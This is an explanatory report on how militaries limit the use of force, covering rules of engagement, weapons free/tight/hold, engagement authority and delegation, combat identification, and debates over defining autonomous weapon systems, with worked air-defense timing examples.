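# Weapons control status, rules of engagement and engagement authority: how militaries limit the use of force, and whether machines can apply the limits

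## What rules decide when a military unit may fire?

Armed forces limit their use of force through several sets of rules that apply at the same time. The best known are rules of engagement (ROE), the directives in which a competent authority states when, where, how and against whom its forces may use force. International law and government policy rank above ROE. Below ROE are narrower orders, such as the weapons control status, which sets how certain an air-defense unit must be of a target's identity before it fires. The last layer determines which commander may give permission to fire. A crew with a contact on its radar may fire only if all five layers allow it.

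Most public writing on these rules comes from the US or NATO. Governments keep much of the rest secret. For example, only parts of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction containing the US standing ROE are public. The general design is known, though, and much of it is in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the US doctrine for air defense. The layers are also easiest to see in air defense, because crews have minutes or seconds to decide about aircraft they often know only as a mark on a screen.

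### From the law down to one commander

In wartime, the broadest limits come from the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, which consists of the treaties and customs that bind every party to a war. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, refrain from attacks they expect to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions. No government can release its forces from these duties. In peacetime the starting point is stricter, because the UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization.

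National policy may then limit force further than the law does, perhaps because the government wants to stop a third state from joining the war or an ally from leaving it.

ROE pass both of these on to the forces. Tobias Vestner's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (Lieber Institute, 2024) borrows a description from the San Remo Handbook, a guide for people who draft ROE, which calls them "a mix of military and political policy requirements" within legal bounds. They are not a branch of law themselves, and commanders may make them stricter than the law but not more permissive. A soldier who breaks a rule of engagement has therefore disobeyed an order but may not have committed a war crime. Following the ROE gives a soldier little protection if the attack is plainly unlawful.

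According to Vestner, rules of engagement also cover the positioning and posture of forces, the use of particular weapons, warnings before firing, and which commander must approve which action. Separate targeting directives restrict what forces may attack, and tactical directives restrict a type of mission or a weapon system. Few soldiers see the full text of the rules. Many carry a card with a simplified version and otherwise rely on their training.

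The weapons control status (free, tight or hold) is a standing order to air-defense units, and engagement authority is the power to permit firing. US doctrine gives that power to the joint force commander, who may delegate it. In practice, these layers overlap. For example, the Joint Chiefs of Staff note that the rules of engagement may include the delegation of engagement authority.

A hypothetical case shows how these limits work together. A warship in wartime detects an approaching aircraft that does not answer on its transponder. If it is an enemy military aircraft, the law of armed conflict lets the ship destroy it without waiting for it to attack. But the government wants to keep the war small and has decided to leave enemy patrols alone outside a certain zone. The aircraft enters the zone, but it is flying just beyond a neighboring state's border, and the ROE forbid firing across that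 border. It then returns to the open sea. The weapons control status is tight, so the crew must positively identify the aircraft as hostile before firing. A silent transponder is not enough, because an airliner with a broken one would look the same. Even after a friendly pilot gets close enough to recognize an enemy bomber, the captain may have to wait if the area air defense commander has kept the authority to engage.

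If the same ship and aircraft meet in peacetime, there is no enemy to attack, and the aircraft has as much right to fly over the high seas as the ship has to sail on them. The government may want the ship to hold its course to make a point, but also want to avoid an incident. The ROE call for radio warnings and perhaps forbid the crew to point a fire-control radar at the aircraft. The weapons control status is hold, and nobody on board has the authority to order a first shot, which leaves self-defense as almost the only ground for firing.

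### The exception that survives every other limit

Under US rules, a unit commander always has the right to defend the unit against a hostile act (an attack or other use of force) or demonstrated hostile intent (the threat of imminent force). The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this an obligation as well as a right. It extends to defending other US forces nearby and anyone else named in the mission's ROE, and it still applies when the unit is under foreign command. US forces in a coalition follow the multinational commander's ROE if the Secretary of Defense agrees. If those rules seem to conflict with the US right of self-defense, US forces refer the question up their own chain of command and follow US rules until it is resolved.

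If the aircraft in the peacetime case launches a missile, the captain needs nobody's permission to fire. But forces should try to de-escalate if time and circumstances permit, and the response should be proportional. Proportional here means that the force may exceed the attacker's, but its nature, duration and scope should go no further than a decisive response requires. This test differs from proportionality in the law of armed conflict, which weighs civilian harm against military gain.

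The self-defense exception means that a unit under weapons hold may still fire. A government can set every other limit to its strictest value and still end up in an exchange of fire because one captain, with perhaps a minute to think, judged that an aircraft was about to attack. That judgment is also the hardest in the system. Anyone can recognize a missile launch once it has happened, but before an attack a crew has to infer intent from behavior, and the tests for doing so are open to argument. An opponent who understands this can stay just short of what counts as a threat. The right of self-defense also belongs to unit commanders, who are responsible for other people, and it isn't obvious how it applies to a boat with no one aboard.

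### Escalation, and rules that limit it by accident

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant, such as the first shot in a standoff, a strike on a new class of target, or the spread of fighting into another country. Leaders may escalate deliberately, but escalation can also happen unintentionally, because a crew makes a mistake or because one side considers an action routine and the other does not.

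Many limits on firing serve other purposes. Arming orders, which state when crews may load or arm munitions, exist partly for ordinary safety. Limits at borders have a legal basis. The Joint Chiefs of Staff treat borders as sovereign lines that forces may not cross without specific authorization, and apply this to reconnaissance flights and potentially to surface-to-air missiles. International air corridors stay open to civilian aircraft, including an adversary's, until the responsible body closes the route and issues a notice to pilots. ROE may also bar air-to-air shots at targets beyond visual range, which makes pilots less likely to shoot down friendly or uninvolved aircraft.

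Each of these rules also prevents one way a small encounter could become a large one. Nobody can fire an unloaded missile in a panic, and a missile that stays on its own side of the border does not bring a third country into the fight. The rules have this effect whatever their purpose, so it helps to have one name for them. An escalation gate is any rule that forbids a use of force until a stated condition is met or a named authority permits it.

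Doctrine can't settle how much such restrictions achieve, and some are arguably counterproductive. A rule that makes a crew wait may push the decision into the last few seconds, when self-defense is the only remaining ground for firing and the crew has no time to check anything.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon system

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition includes such systems even when a person supervises them and can override them.

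The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to promote and strengthen the law of armed conflict, gives a very similar definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025 and reissued in March 2026. The paper adds that, after a person activates the weapon, its sensors trigger the use of force when they detect something that fits a generalized target profile, such as the shape, speed or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will strike, or when or where. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, so it includes mines and the close-in guns that ships use to shoot down incoming missiles. It excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that was already defined. The paper also leaves aside software that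 only helps people decide.

Much of the disagreement over these two similar definitions is about the word "select". In Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview, Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, describes a missile that hunts radars. A pilot launches it toward a place where he believes there is an enemy radar. The missile flies some distance, switches on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it. No human can control it after launch, even if the radar turns out to be on the roof of a school. Horowitz classes this missile as semi-autonomous. But it uses a sensor to find a target by its signature, with no human involved after launch, which is roughly what the ICRC describes, so someone could reasonably call it autonomous. The classification depends on whether the pilot selected that radar or only a place to look for one.

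Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that autonomy is a matter of how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets, rather than a yes-or-no question. People who use the same term may mean anything from a cruise missile that can work without GPS to a machine that chooses for itself whom to kill. They trace part of the public rupture in 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic to this confusion, since Anthropic's chief executive spoke of "fully autonomous weapons" and the Pentagon of "autonomous weapon systems". A spectrum probably describes the technology more accurately, but it is less useful for drafting a prohibition, which has to specify which weapons it covers.

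On 4 September 2026 a UN group of governmental experts in Geneva adopted by consensus a characterization of *lethal* autonomous weapon systems, which Aurel Sari examines in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), had required a "functionally integrated" combination. Sari thinks the change matters, although the group's chair said it did not. In a network where any sensor may feed any weapon, the new wording could cover components that merely might contribute to an attack, and the combination that counts as the weapon could change with the circumstances. The ICRC (2026) had called the July draft of the same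 paragraph "workable and principled" and warned states against narrowing it.

According to a United Nations transcript, the chair clarified that a system still fits the characterization if people give it a category of targets and it determines for itself which objects in that category to engage. A list of permitted target types in the rules of engagement therefore does not mean that a human selects the targets.

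Neither definition is settled. In November 2026 the states party to the weapons convention gave its group of experts two years to develop an instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story. The directive's wording may have changed since.

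### The person whom the rules assume

Every limit described so far was written for a trained person to interpret. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders to train their forces in the ROE as well as issue them, because applying the wording takes judgment. "If time and circumstances permit" does not specify a number of seconds, and a person has to understand the situation to decide whether a response is "sufficient to respond decisively."

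The ICRC argues that the legal rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions require human judgment about the particular context, and that people cannot hand that judgment to a machine. A commander who uses an autonomous weapon doesn't know the specific target, and so must assess beforehand every strike the weapon might carry out, across the whole area and period in which it is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. That is only possible if the area, period and range of targets are narrow. Militaries have mostly kept them narrow, which leaves the machine little to interpret. They typically use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, with an operator who can intervene.

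That arrangement may not last. Bloomberg reporters reviewed an unpublished April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine. According to their report, which NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told them that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

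Some limits need less interpretation than others. A computer can compare a position with a border on a map, for example. Vestner, in the Lieber Institute article, proposes using ROE to govern military AI. They could set the zone where operators may use a system, the tasks it may perform, time checks, targets it must not engage, and the point at which it has to flag something unexpected so that the operator can ask a superior. Most of these rules are still addressed to the operator. It is much harder to say how the machine itself should apply a phrase like "demonstrated hostile intent" when the link is down and it cannot reach an operator.

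## What do weapons free, tight and hold permit?

The weapons control status applies to fighters, missile batteries and even soldiers firing rifles at low-flying aircraft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define three settings in their 2017 air-defense doctrine. Under weapons free, the least restrictive, a unit may engage any target that it has not positively identified as friendly. Under weapons tight, the normal status, it may fire only at targets identified as hostile. Under weapons hold, it may fire only in self-defense or on orders from a proper higher authority. The rules of engagement still apply under all three. The area air defense commander, who directs air defense for the joint force, sets the status and may delegate the power to change it.

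### Who has to prove what

Weapons free and weapons tight differ in how a crew may treat a contact that nobody can identify. Under tight, the crew may shoot only if they have evidence that the contact is hostile. Under free, they may shoot unless they have evidence that it is friendly, which shifts the burden of proof from the crew to the pilot they might fire at.

Suppose ten aircraft approach an airfield, and seven correctly answer a coded radio challenge from a system called identification, friend or foe (IFF). The three that don't answer are two enemy bombers and a friendly aircraft with a damaged transponder. Under weapons free, the defenders may fire at all three, which stops the bombers but probably kills the friendly crew. Under weapons tight, they may not fire at any of the three until someone learns more, and by then the bombers may have reached the airfield. The defenders have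 the same information in both cases, so the commander's choice of status determines whether the airfield or the friendly crew bears the risk.

Under weapons hold, a crew may fire only in self-defense or when ordered to, even if it is certain that an aircraft is an enemy bomber. A commander might set weapons hold when a large friendly force is about to fly home through the area, or in a crisis where the government doesn't want a battery to fire the first shot.

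A free status makes sense in airspace where nothing unidentified should be flying. The Joint Chiefs of Staff mention weapons free zones around key government infrastructure while the surrounding areas are tight or hold. Pilots with permission to enter such a zone can be expected to prove that they have it.

Public definitions don't quite agree on how much proof tight requires. People usually say it requires positive identification, meaning identification from physical evidence. But the 2017 doctrine uses the word "positively" only for the friendly targets exempt under free. Under tight, the target must be "identified as hostile in accordance with current ROE", and those rules may accept less than physical evidence. A commander could therefore make tight similar to free by relaxing the identification criteria, without announcing a change of status.

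The U.S. Marine Corps' *Antiair Warfare* (2021) sets a stricter rule for missile units firing into airspace reserved for fighters. They may fire only if the target has been positively identified as hostile, a higher authority has identified or assigned it, or they are defending themselves.

NATO uses the same three terms with closely similar meanings. There is less current national doctrine for comparison than one might expect. For example, Britain's military doctrine center, DCDC, withdrew its manual *Joint Air Defence* in March 2019 without a direct replacement.

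The American wording may have changed too. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* refers to a new edition of the joint doctrine dated 6 April 2023. It attributes only small changes to that edition, such as "achieving" in place of "attaining" in one definition. However, the summary covers changes to an Air Force publication, so it might not include a reworded weapons control status. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023), a manual shared by the US services, has more detail on identification and drones. Readers need a government account to download it, and some appendices are on a classified network.

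### Why a warning does not change the status

Air-defense units also receive a color-coded warning of how likely an attack is, but the warning does not give anyone permission to fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define white as meaning that an attack by hostile aircraft or missiles is improbable, yellow that it is probable, and red that it is imminent or in progress.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against automatically linking the weapons control status to the warning, for example by having red always mean weapons free, although that would be simpler. When the warning changes, commanders should consider a list of responses that includes changing the weapons control status. They might also bring weapons to a higher state of readiness, launch fighters waiting on the ground, pull vulnerable radar aircraft back from the front, or switch off transmitters that the enemy could locate.

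There are good reasons to keep the warning level separate from the weapons control status. An enemy raid may arrive just as friendly strike aircraft are returning, short of fuel and some of them damaged. The warning is then red just when an unidentified contact is most likely to be friendly, and going to weapons free could destroy more friendly aircraft than the raid would. Conversely, a closed zone around a government building can stay at weapons free even when nobody expects an attack.

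Coupling the status to the warning would arguably also let the opponent influence when the defender may fire. An air force that massed bombers near a border would raise the warning level, and every battery on the other side would then need less proof before firing. Because a commander has to change the status separately, someone can first ask whether the bombers are a bluff. In the terms used here, the status is an escalation gate, unlike the warning.

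The warning has its own rule for local changes. The area air defense commander sets a baseline level, and regional or sector commanders may set a higher level for their own areas but not a lower one.

Both the warning and the status may differ between ballistic missiles and "air-breathing" threats, which include aircraft and cruise missiles. A theater could be at red for missiles and white for aircraft. Looser permission against ballistic missiles is easy to defend, because no airliner flies a ballistic trajectory. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend that the rules of engagement normally allow immediate fire at both ballistic and cruise missiles once sensors detect them, because of their distinctive flight profiles, their possible warheads and the little time available. The flight-profile argument seems weaker for cruise missiles, which fly more like aircraft.

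### Orders about a single target

A status applies until someone changes it. During a fight, controllers also use fire control orders to start or stop particular shots. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list three primary ones.

"Engage" directs or authorizes a unit to fire at a designated target. A battery under weapons hold may fire only on this order or in self-defense. "Cease engagement", also called "cease fire" in this doctrine, stops the firing sequence against a designated target, but the crew may keep tracking it and missiles already in flight may continue to intercept. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop firing, and the crew must also prevent missiles in flight from intercepting, if technically possible.

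The difference between "cease engagement" and "hold fire" matters most when somebody has made a mistake. If two batteries are shooting at one bomber and a controller wants to save missiles, "cease engagement" is enough, because it does no harm if a missile already in flight hits the bomber. If the controller realizes that the bomber is a friendly transport, he or she has to order "hold fire". Even that may come too late, because some missiles can't be recalled.

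"Hold fire" is also easy to confuse with "weapons hold", a standing status that doesn't apply to missiles already launched. The risk is greater because US forces generally pass the status by voice and tactical chat instead of over the data links that carry radar tracks. A person has to hear or read it correctly and then remember which area and weapons it covers.

### Different rules for different areas and weapons

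Commanders may apply several statuses at once, each set for a particular area, time and type of weapon. A long-range missile battery could be on hold while the short-range guns beside it are tight. This might suit a commander who worries about what a missile could hit far away but still wants the base to defend itself.

Weapon engagement zones determine which type of weapon is normally responsible for a block of airspace. Surface-to-air missiles are responsible in a missile engagement zone, and fighters in a fighter engagement zone. Where the two overlap on the map, planners may separate them by height. At sea, a missile zone usually moves with the ship it protects, such as an aircraft carrier. The weapons control status still applies inside a zone. Zones reduce the chance that two units waste missiles on one target, or that a missile battery hits a friendly fighter chasing the same enemy.

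Planners can also let fighters and surface-to-air missiles engage targets in the same airspace, called a joint engagement zone. The Joint Chiefs of Staff consider this appropriate only when commanders have high confidence in the shared radar picture and can prevent the missiles from hitting friendly fighters. Commanders might accept some risk to those fighters when low-flying cruise missiles are approaching and every available weapon must be able to fire at them.

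The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory with no authority of its own, describes smaller zones called base defense zones. Each extends only as far as the base's short-range weapons can reach and has its own procedures for entering, leaving and answering IFF challenges.

All these lines can be hard to obey. An enemy aircraft can cross from one sector into the next in the middle of an engagement, so planners may create buffer zones where one region can authorize fire into its neighbor's airspace. A soldier aiming by eye often can't tell where a zone ends, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise commanders to put friendly air corridors, where possible, outside the range of units that rely only on visual identification.

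The 2017 doctrine allows a different status for ballistic missiles but doesn't provide a separate one for small drones. A commander could get much the same effect by setting one status for the guns that protect a base against drones and another for the base's larger missiles. According to the U.S. Air Force, commanders often delegate authority for this close-in defense, including defense against small drones, to the individual services.

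Choosing the right setting for those guns is harder. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that many friendly small drones carry no IFF equipment and look similar or identical to the enemy's. Under weapons free, such a friendly drone is usually a permitted target because the crew can't identify it as friendly. Under weapons tight, the crew may not be able to identify an enemy drone as hostile until it is too close. The doctrine calls for planning ahead and writing specific procedures for where and how friendly drones may fly, which help only if the drones' operators follow them.

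### How a contact gets its label

A radar return becomes a "track" once a person or a computer judges it to be an object worth following. Combat identification is the process of characterizing a track well enough to support a decision to fire. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) divides it into three levels. The first sorts tracks into friend, foe or neutral, the second identifies the type of aircraft, and the third tries to determine its intent. Weapons free and weapons tight depend on the first level. Self-defense against an attack that hasn't happened yet depends on the third, which is usually the hardest to establish.

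Positive identification can come from an IFF reply, from seeing the aircraft, or from knowing where it took off. Controllers may also match a radar contact to a position report received over an authenticated radio link. Some sensors can recognize an aircraft from its physical characteristics without the pilot's cooperation. Most of these methods identify friendly aircraft better than enemy ones, because friendly aircraft carry equipment that identifies them. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply proves little. This is one reason crews can often meet the test for weapons free quickly but may struggle to meet the test for weapons tight.

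Procedural identification relies on behavior. Planners publish routes, heights, times and maneuvers, and crews assume that an aircraft that keeps to them is friendly. If an aircraft breaks these rules and nobody has positively identified it, crews may assume that it is hostile. US submarine bases use a version of this idea in peacetime. According to the U.S. Air Force, the Federal Aviation Administration closed the airspace over the bases at Bangor, Washington, and Kings Bay, Georgia, in 2005 and 2006. The closures reduce low flights over the bases, so an aircraft that does enter stands out and alerts the security force, although its presence alone doesn't make it hostile.

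An enemy who learns the safe route can use it, and a damaged friendly aircraft may be unable to follow it. For damaged aircraft, the U.S. Marine Corps has "lame duck" procedures, which let those without a radio or working IFF return in a way that defenders will recognize. Procedural methods keep working when the enemy jams radios and radars, so the Marine Corps uses them as a backup for control by radar and radio. The U.S. Air Force prefers electronic identification where available, as the fastest and most reliable method, and considers visual and procedural methods less practical.

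Crews sometimes use "formation assessment", which applies one aircraft's identification to others that appear to be flying with it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this "guilt by association" and acknowledge that it can lead crews to label a friendly aircraft hostile, or an enemy aircraft friendly if it has joined a friendly formation.

The identification matrix combines these methods into a logic tree that labels each track friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown, and follows it for as long as it stays in the area. A real matrix depends on the operation, but a simplified one might ask these questions in order:

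1. Has the contact given a valid military IFF reply, or has someone otherwise confirmed that it is friendly? If so, label it friendly.
2. Does physical evidence show that it is an enemy aircraft? If so, label it hostile.
3. Does it match a known civilian flight? If so, label it neutral.
4. Is it following the published military procedures? If so, assume that it is friendly.
5. Is it breaking them in a way that the current criteria treat as hostile? If so, label it hostile. Otherwise, leave it unknown.

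The joint force commander approves the criteria for each label, including "hostile", and what the label means, and can change them as the operation develops. The same type of aircraft behaving the same way could therefore be labelled "unknown" on Monday and "hostile" on Tuesday.

There may be a good reason for a change. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of many simultaneous attacks by aircraft and cruise missiles, perhaps with weapons of mass destruction. A commander might then accept weaker identification, and more danger to friendly aircraft, to keep even one attacker from getting through. The Joint Chiefs leave that choice to the commander and give no numerical threshold for confidence.

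Even with fixed criteria, two crews may see different identification information because their data links and displays differ. For this reason, the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggest limiting the number of labels. They also want crews to resolve as much ambiguity as time allows before firing. Some ships and missile batteries can assign labels automatically, which saves time but may repeat a mistake before anyone can catch it.

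### One battery, four contacts

Suppose a missile battery is guarding an airfield in wartime and has four contacts on its screen. The first is a friendly fighter that has answered the IFF challenge. The second is an airliner, correctly identified as neutral. The third is silent and away from any published route, and it remains unknown under the criteria in force. The fourth is a bomber that a friendly pilot has seen and recognized as the enemy's. Assume that the battery has engagement authority and that the rules of engagement add no special restriction on firing at enemy aircraft. The table shows what the battery may do.

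| Contact | Free, no self-defense trigger | Tight, no self-defense trigger | Hold, no self-defense trigger | Any status, with a self-defense trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly fighter | May not fire | May not fire | May not fire | May shoot down a missile that directly threatens the battery |
| Neutral airliner | The status alone does not forbid firing, but the law and the ROE do | May not fire | May not fire | May fire if it is in fact attacking or about to attack |
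| Unknown aircraft | May fire | May not fire unless it becomes identified as hostile | May fire only on order | May fire |
| Hostile bomber | May fire | May fire | May fire only on order | May fire |

Read literally, the definition of weapons free exempts only targets positively identified as *friendly*, and a neutral airliner is not friendly. The law of armed conflict and the ROE protect it, and the definition includes them through the phrase "in accordance with current ROE". A machine programmed with the three statuses but not the surrounding rules would lack that protection. If the crew fails to recognize the airliner, it counts as an unknown aircraft, and weapons free allows them to fire at it.

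The friendly fighter's entry in the last column comes from a note in the 2017 doctrine. Under weapons free or tight, any unit directly threatened by a missile may normally engage it, "friend or foe". Under hold, the unit may do the same in self-defense. The note covers only the missile and not the aircraft that launched it, whose pilot may have misidentified the battery.

The hardest case involving the bomber is when the battery is under weapons hold and the bomber is heading for the airfield, not the battery. If the bomber showed hostile intent, a battery protecting a US airfield could invoke the right to defend other US forces nearby. The U.S. Air Force is more cautious in its 2025 advisory, which says that self-defense "may or may not extend to defense of others" and that the special instructions for the operation normally determine whether it does. If they limit self-defense to the unit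 itself, the battery needs an order before it can fire on the bomber.

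## Who may authorize an engagement, and when is that authority delegated?

To fire on a bomber, a battery under weapons hold needs an order from someone with engagement authority. In a US joint force, the joint force commander may delegate this authority as far down as a single missile crew. How far the commander delegates it depends mostly on the type of target and the time available, but also on how much senior leaders worry that a junior officer could start or widen a war.

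### Three separate powers

The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish three powers that different officers may hold: identifying a contact, committing a unit against it and engaging it.

Identification authority is the power to label a contact, for example as friendly or hostile. The area air defense commander sets the policy and normally delegates the labelling to units closer to the fighting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that those units must be able to label contacts in real time.

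Commit authority is the power to order a unit to prepare to engage. An officer who holds it may send a fighter to intercept a contact or tell a missile battery to track and target it. Firing requires engagement authority, and an officer who holds both powers must still make a separate decision to fire.

Delegating commit authority but not the authority to fire saves time without giving up control. Suppose an unidentified aircraft is ten minutes from the coast. A sector commander with commit authority can send two fighters immediately, while a general decides whether they may shoot. If the general refuses, the fighters fly home, having wasted some fuel. If the sector commander had to ask before sending them, permission to fire might arrive before any fighter was close enough to shoot. Preparing to fire still carries some risk, because a pilot who detects a fire-control radar pointing at him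 may conclude that an attack is coming.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that as a conflict progresses, the joint force commander may delegate commit authority to regional or sector commanders but keep engagement authority at the top or with the area air defense commander, "to prevent inadvertent escalation by a lower-level command". The worry is reasonable, since Soviet officers in Cuba ordered the shootdown of an American U-2 reconnaissance plane in October 1962 without Moscow's approval. Keeping engagement authority at a high level doesn't affect the right of self-defense.

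### How far down engagement authority goes

The area air defense commander usually comes from whichever part of the force has the most air-defense capability, and often also commands the joint force's air operations. In a large theater, regional commanders may serve under the area commander, and sector commanders under them. Battalion fire direction centers and individual firing units are below the sectors. Engagement authority can be held at any of these levels.

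Engagement authority can also be held at several levels at once, because commanders may set a different level for each kind of target. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's example, the lowest-level short-range crews may decide to fire at cruise missiles and drones, and missile batteries may decide to fire at ballistic missiles. The decision to fire at enemy aircraft normally stays with the sector commander or someone higher.

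The doctrine gives no reason for this split, but speed probably explains much of it. The consequences of a mistake matter too, since shooting down a friendly drone destroys a machine, while shooting down a friendly or civilian aircraft can kill the people on board.

The main exception is for the interceptors that defend the United States itself against long-range ballistic missiles. Permission to fire them, called weapons release authority, originates with the president. The rule that decisions about missiles belong to the crew therefore applies to defense within a theater.

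The Joint Chiefs of Staff want the naval commander to have enough authority to defend the fleet, including authority to engage the submarines, patrol boats and aircraft that carry missiles. This is much broader than permission to shoot down the missiles, because destroying an incoming missile kills nobody, while sinking a submarine that might launch one kills its crew and could turn a skirmish into a war.

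Army officers command the U.S. Army's air-defense missile units and are responsible for protecting whatever the joint force commander tells them to protect, but the area air defense commander, often an Air Force general, controls when the units fire. An Army officer can therefore be responsible for defending a port without having the authority to order a shot in its defense. In its air-defense manual, *FM 3-01* (2020), the Army concedes that this "can appear problematic" and relies on both commanders working toward the same goal. It also places a fire control officer beside whoever holds engagement authority, with voice and data links to get decisions to the batteries quickly.

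The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the U.S. Air Force differ somewhat on whether to delegate engagement authority when in doubt. The Joint Chiefs advise a control center to retain the authority if it can manage the battle adequately. They make an exception for ballistic missile defense, where authority should go to the lowest practical level because there is so little time. The Air Force's 2025 advisory on defending air bases applies the "lowest practical level" to air-defense authorities in general. Both allow commanders to adjust to circumstances, but a commander who starts from the Air Force's position will probably delegate sooner.

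According to the U.S. Army, when an air attack is imminent or the fighting intensifies, a commander may delegate engagement authority as far down as the leader of an Avenger team, a small crew whose vehicle carries short-range missiles. The commander remains responsible for what the team does.

Delegation can also be temporary, and then the main danger is that two people think they hold the authority, or that nobody does. When a radar aircraft takes over a sector from a control center on the ground, the Joint Chiefs of Staff require the control center, the aircraft and the units under them to acknowledge the transfer, and to do so again when the control center takes the sector back. The next higher headquarters also acknowledges each change.

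### Asking before each shot

Ground-based missile units normally work under either centralized or decentralized control. Under centralized control, a unit must ask a higher level for permission to engage each track. Under decentralized control, the higher level watches and steps in only when necessary, for example to stop a unit from firing at a friendly aircraft or two units from firing at the same target.

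If the controller is slow or distracted, a unit under centralized control doesn't fire, and the enemy may get through. A unit under decentralized control fires, and may shoot down a friendly aircraft that the controller would have recognized. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call decentralized control the normal mode but say that commanders normally use centralized control against aircraft. This is consistent with keeping engagement authority over aircraft at sector level or above.

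In both modes, the weapons control status still determines which targets a battery may fire at. The mode determines whether the battery has to ask permission before firing.

### How many requests fit into 83 seconds

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows why authority to engage missiles has to be low in the chain of command. A cruise missile flies at 300 meters per second toward a battery that first detects it at 25 kilometers, so it will arrive in about 83 seconds. The crew wants to destroy it at least 3 kilometers away. The battery's interceptor averages 900 meters per second. The crew needs 20 seconds to identify the missile and 10 to launch, and each request to a higher level takes 15 seconds, including the answer.

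| Step | Seconds used | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| The battery detects the missile at 25 km | 0 | 83 |
| The missile's last 3 km, which are too close | 10 | 73 |
| The interceptor's flight out to 3 km | 3 | 70 |
| Launch preparation | 10 | 60 |
| Identification | 20 | 40 |
| Request to the sector commander | 15 | 25 |
| Request from the sector to the regional commander | 15 | 10 |
| Request from the region to the area air defense commander | 15 | Too late |

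There is time for only two requests. If the area air defense commander has kept engagement authority, the battery can't get an answer in time. It can then fire only in self-defense, and only if the missile is aimed at something that self-defense covers.

There is time for two requests only if the crew plans to launch a single interceptor. Suppose the crew wants to see whether the first interceptor hits and still have time for another, and needs 15 seconds to check and launch again. The first interceptor then has to meet the missile about 8.5 kilometers out. That leaves just under 16 seconds for permission, enough for one request, so one level of approval has to be dropped. If the incoming missile flies twice as fast, only about 3 seconds remain for permission even if the crew plans a single shot, which is too little for any request.

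An aircraft leaves more time to ask for permission. A bomber flying at 250 meters per second, detected at 150 kilometers, takes 400 seconds to come within 50 kilometers. If the battery has to hit it by then and works at the same speeds, more than five minutes remain for permission, enough for 20 requests, so time pressure by itself doesn't justify letting the battery decide.

The 15 seconds per request is the least certain number, because it assumes that each superior is at a console, sees the same radar picture and has nothing else to do. If eight batteries each report a missile at the same moment and the sector commander answers one at a time, the eighth battery waits two minutes, which is longer than the missile it reported takes to arrive. The Joint Chiefs of Staff similarly say that no single commander can control in detail what many units do in a complex operation.

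If an airborne radar detected the original missile at 50 kilometers, the battery would gain another 83 seconds and have more than enough time for all three requests. A low-flying missile may stay below the horizon of a ground radar until it is close, so better radar coverage can help more than a faster interceptor.

The other remedy is to decide beforehand. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend that forces develop, test and rehearse responses before the fighting, and consider these preplanned responses especially important against ballistic missiles. The area air defense commander might decide on Monday that any battery may fire at a ballistic missile heading for a listed port. If one appears on Thursday, a battery can fire without asking. The commander has still exercised judgment, but about a kind of situation rather than that particular missile, so the decision can't take account of anything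 unusual about Thursday.

### When a unit loses contact

A unit may also be unable to ask for permission to engage because its radios and data links have failed or the enemy is jamming them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call operating in this condition "autonomous operations". This report uses the term "independent operation" because the unit still has a human crew. Independent operation begins only when the unit has lost voice, data link and tactical chat with its higher headquarters, so a crew that has lost its data link but can still type messages has to keep asking for permission.

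In independent operation, the unit's commander takes full responsibility for controlling its weapons and engaging hostile targets. The existing rules of engagement, weapons control status and earlier orders still apply, so a battery under weapons tight stays under weapons tight. A battery under weapons hold may fire only in self-defense or under an order it already has, because no new order can reach it.

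The last status may be badly out of date. A battery under weapons free when the link fails may keep treating unidentified aircraft as permitted targets after its headquarters has switched to weapons tight for a returning friendly raid. It also misses any "hold fire" order and the identifications that other radars would have supplied, so the crew has less information at a time when it has more freedom to decide. In January 2020, for example, an Iranian missile unit that had no contact with its command shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752.

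The doctrine leaves a harder case open. Suppose the area air defense commander has kept engagement authority over aircraft, the battery is under weapons tight, and the link fails as a hostile bomber approaches. The crew's commander now has "full responsibility" for engaging hostile targets, which suggests that the battery may fire. But the existing rules of engagement still apply, and they may reserve the decision for the area commander. On a literal reading, the restriction lapses with the link if it was only part of centralized control, but survives if it was in the rules of engagement. An enemy who jams the link could therefore either free the battery to fire or stop it from firing, and neither side may know in advance which will happen.

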